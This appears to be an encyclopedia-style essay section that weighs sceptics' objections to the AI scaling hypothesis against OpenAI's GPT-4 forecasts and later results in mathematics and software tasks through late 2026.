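Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, attacked the belief in scaling a year before GPT-4. In the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he argued that scaling laws are observations rather than laws of nature and might stop holding, as Moore's law might for computer chips. He also objected that the measures that improve with scale don't capture genuine comprehension.

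OpenAI's forecasts answer the first objection only up to GPT-4's scale. It is impressive that one loss curve held for another factor of 10,000 in compute, but extending it by the next factor of ten is still an extrapolation. The forecasts do little to answer the second objection, since a model could predict code very well without understanding much else.

Other sceptics accept that loss is predictable but deny that it matters much, because users care more about which new tasks a model can do than about how well it predicts the next word. These sceptics see no pattern in how new abilities have appeared that would justify expecting more of them. The best reply in OpenAI's own work is the HumanEval forecast, which used smaller models to predict a useful ability, passing programming tests. But the forecast covers only part of one benchmark, and the small models already had the ability to some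 degree.

Sceptics also point out that a trend can end without any sign in the earlier data. Processor clock speeds rose for decades until manufacturers decided in the 2000s that further increases weren't worthwhile. Airliners stopped getting faster in the 1970s, mainly because airlines preferred to save fuel. Similarly, AI developers might run short of good training text or find that larger models are too expensive to sell. A loss forecast can't rule this out, because it only predicts the loss a model would reach if a laboratory trained it.

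*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) separates two beliefs that are often both called the scaling hypothesis. The weak version is that a model's error falls as a power law in compute. The strong version is that new cognitive abilities unexpectedly emerge as the error falls. The paper argues that researchers could disprove the weak version but not the strong one, because the strong version doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when.

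OpenAI's loss forecast is a good test of the weak version, because the power law would have failed if GPT-4's loss had been far above the curve. The coding forecast falls between the two versions. It named an ability and a value in advance, so its success doesn't support the strong version, which concerns abilities that nobody expected. People who cite GPT-4's predictability as evidence that larger models will acquire human-level intelligence are using a test of the weak version to support the strong one.

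### Expectations and results by late 2026

The strongest reply to the sceptics is that many abilities are more regular than they look. Ruan and colleagues found this for several abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly. They explain the apparent irregularity by assuming that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into general ability. They could also predict how much two common techniques, step-by-step reasoning and taking the most frequent of several answers, would help stronger models.

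The boundaries that Zhang and colleagues fitted to scores after post-training support a similar reply to the sceptics for finished models. Together, the two studies show that it is wrong to deny any regular relationship between scale and useful abilities. But Ruan and colleagues' method requires the predicted model's scores on other benchmarks, and Zhang and colleagues found that mathematics scores kept rising past their old boundary. Neither method would have let OpenAI predict in 2022 what GPT-4 would be able to do.

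Supporters of scaling have also changed what they mean by it. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* describes two paradigms that the company scales, the older pre-training and a newer one that teaches models to reason before they answer. The 2023 forecasts covered only pre-training.

Progress since GPT-4.5 has been fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, projected that if the length of tasks AI systems could handle kept doubling about every seven months, they might complete software tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. By December 2026, the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

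Models improved at mathematics even faster than experts had expected. In a study that the report cites, the experts gave a 50% chance that models would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult benchmark, by 2027 and 75% by 2030. In September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest level.

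These results are strong evidence against the view that progress would stop soon after GPT-4. No general plateau followed the late-2024 reports of slowing returns, which Narayanan and colleagues took as a sign that the industry's confidence was fading. The sceptics' claim that scaling alone won't produce human-level intelligence is harder to judge, because developers have kept changing their methods as well as increasing compute.

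The same results give little reason to trust forecasts of AI progress. Experts who knew about scaling laws still underestimated progress in mathematics by years. Bowman describes an earlier case, a 2021 competition that offered forecasters money, evidence and access to specialists. Within a year, language models had exceeded the consensus forecast for 2024 on both tasks in the competition. GPT-4 then exceeded the forecast for 2025 on the one task for which OpenAI reported a result.

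The projection for software tasks did better, but it is a different kind of forecast from OpenAI's. It extends a trend over calendar time, which reflects the combined effect of more compute, better data and better methods. A government can use such a trend to plan for the next few years, but a laboratory can't use it to find out what a particular model will be able to do before training it, which is what OpenAI set out to learn in 2023.
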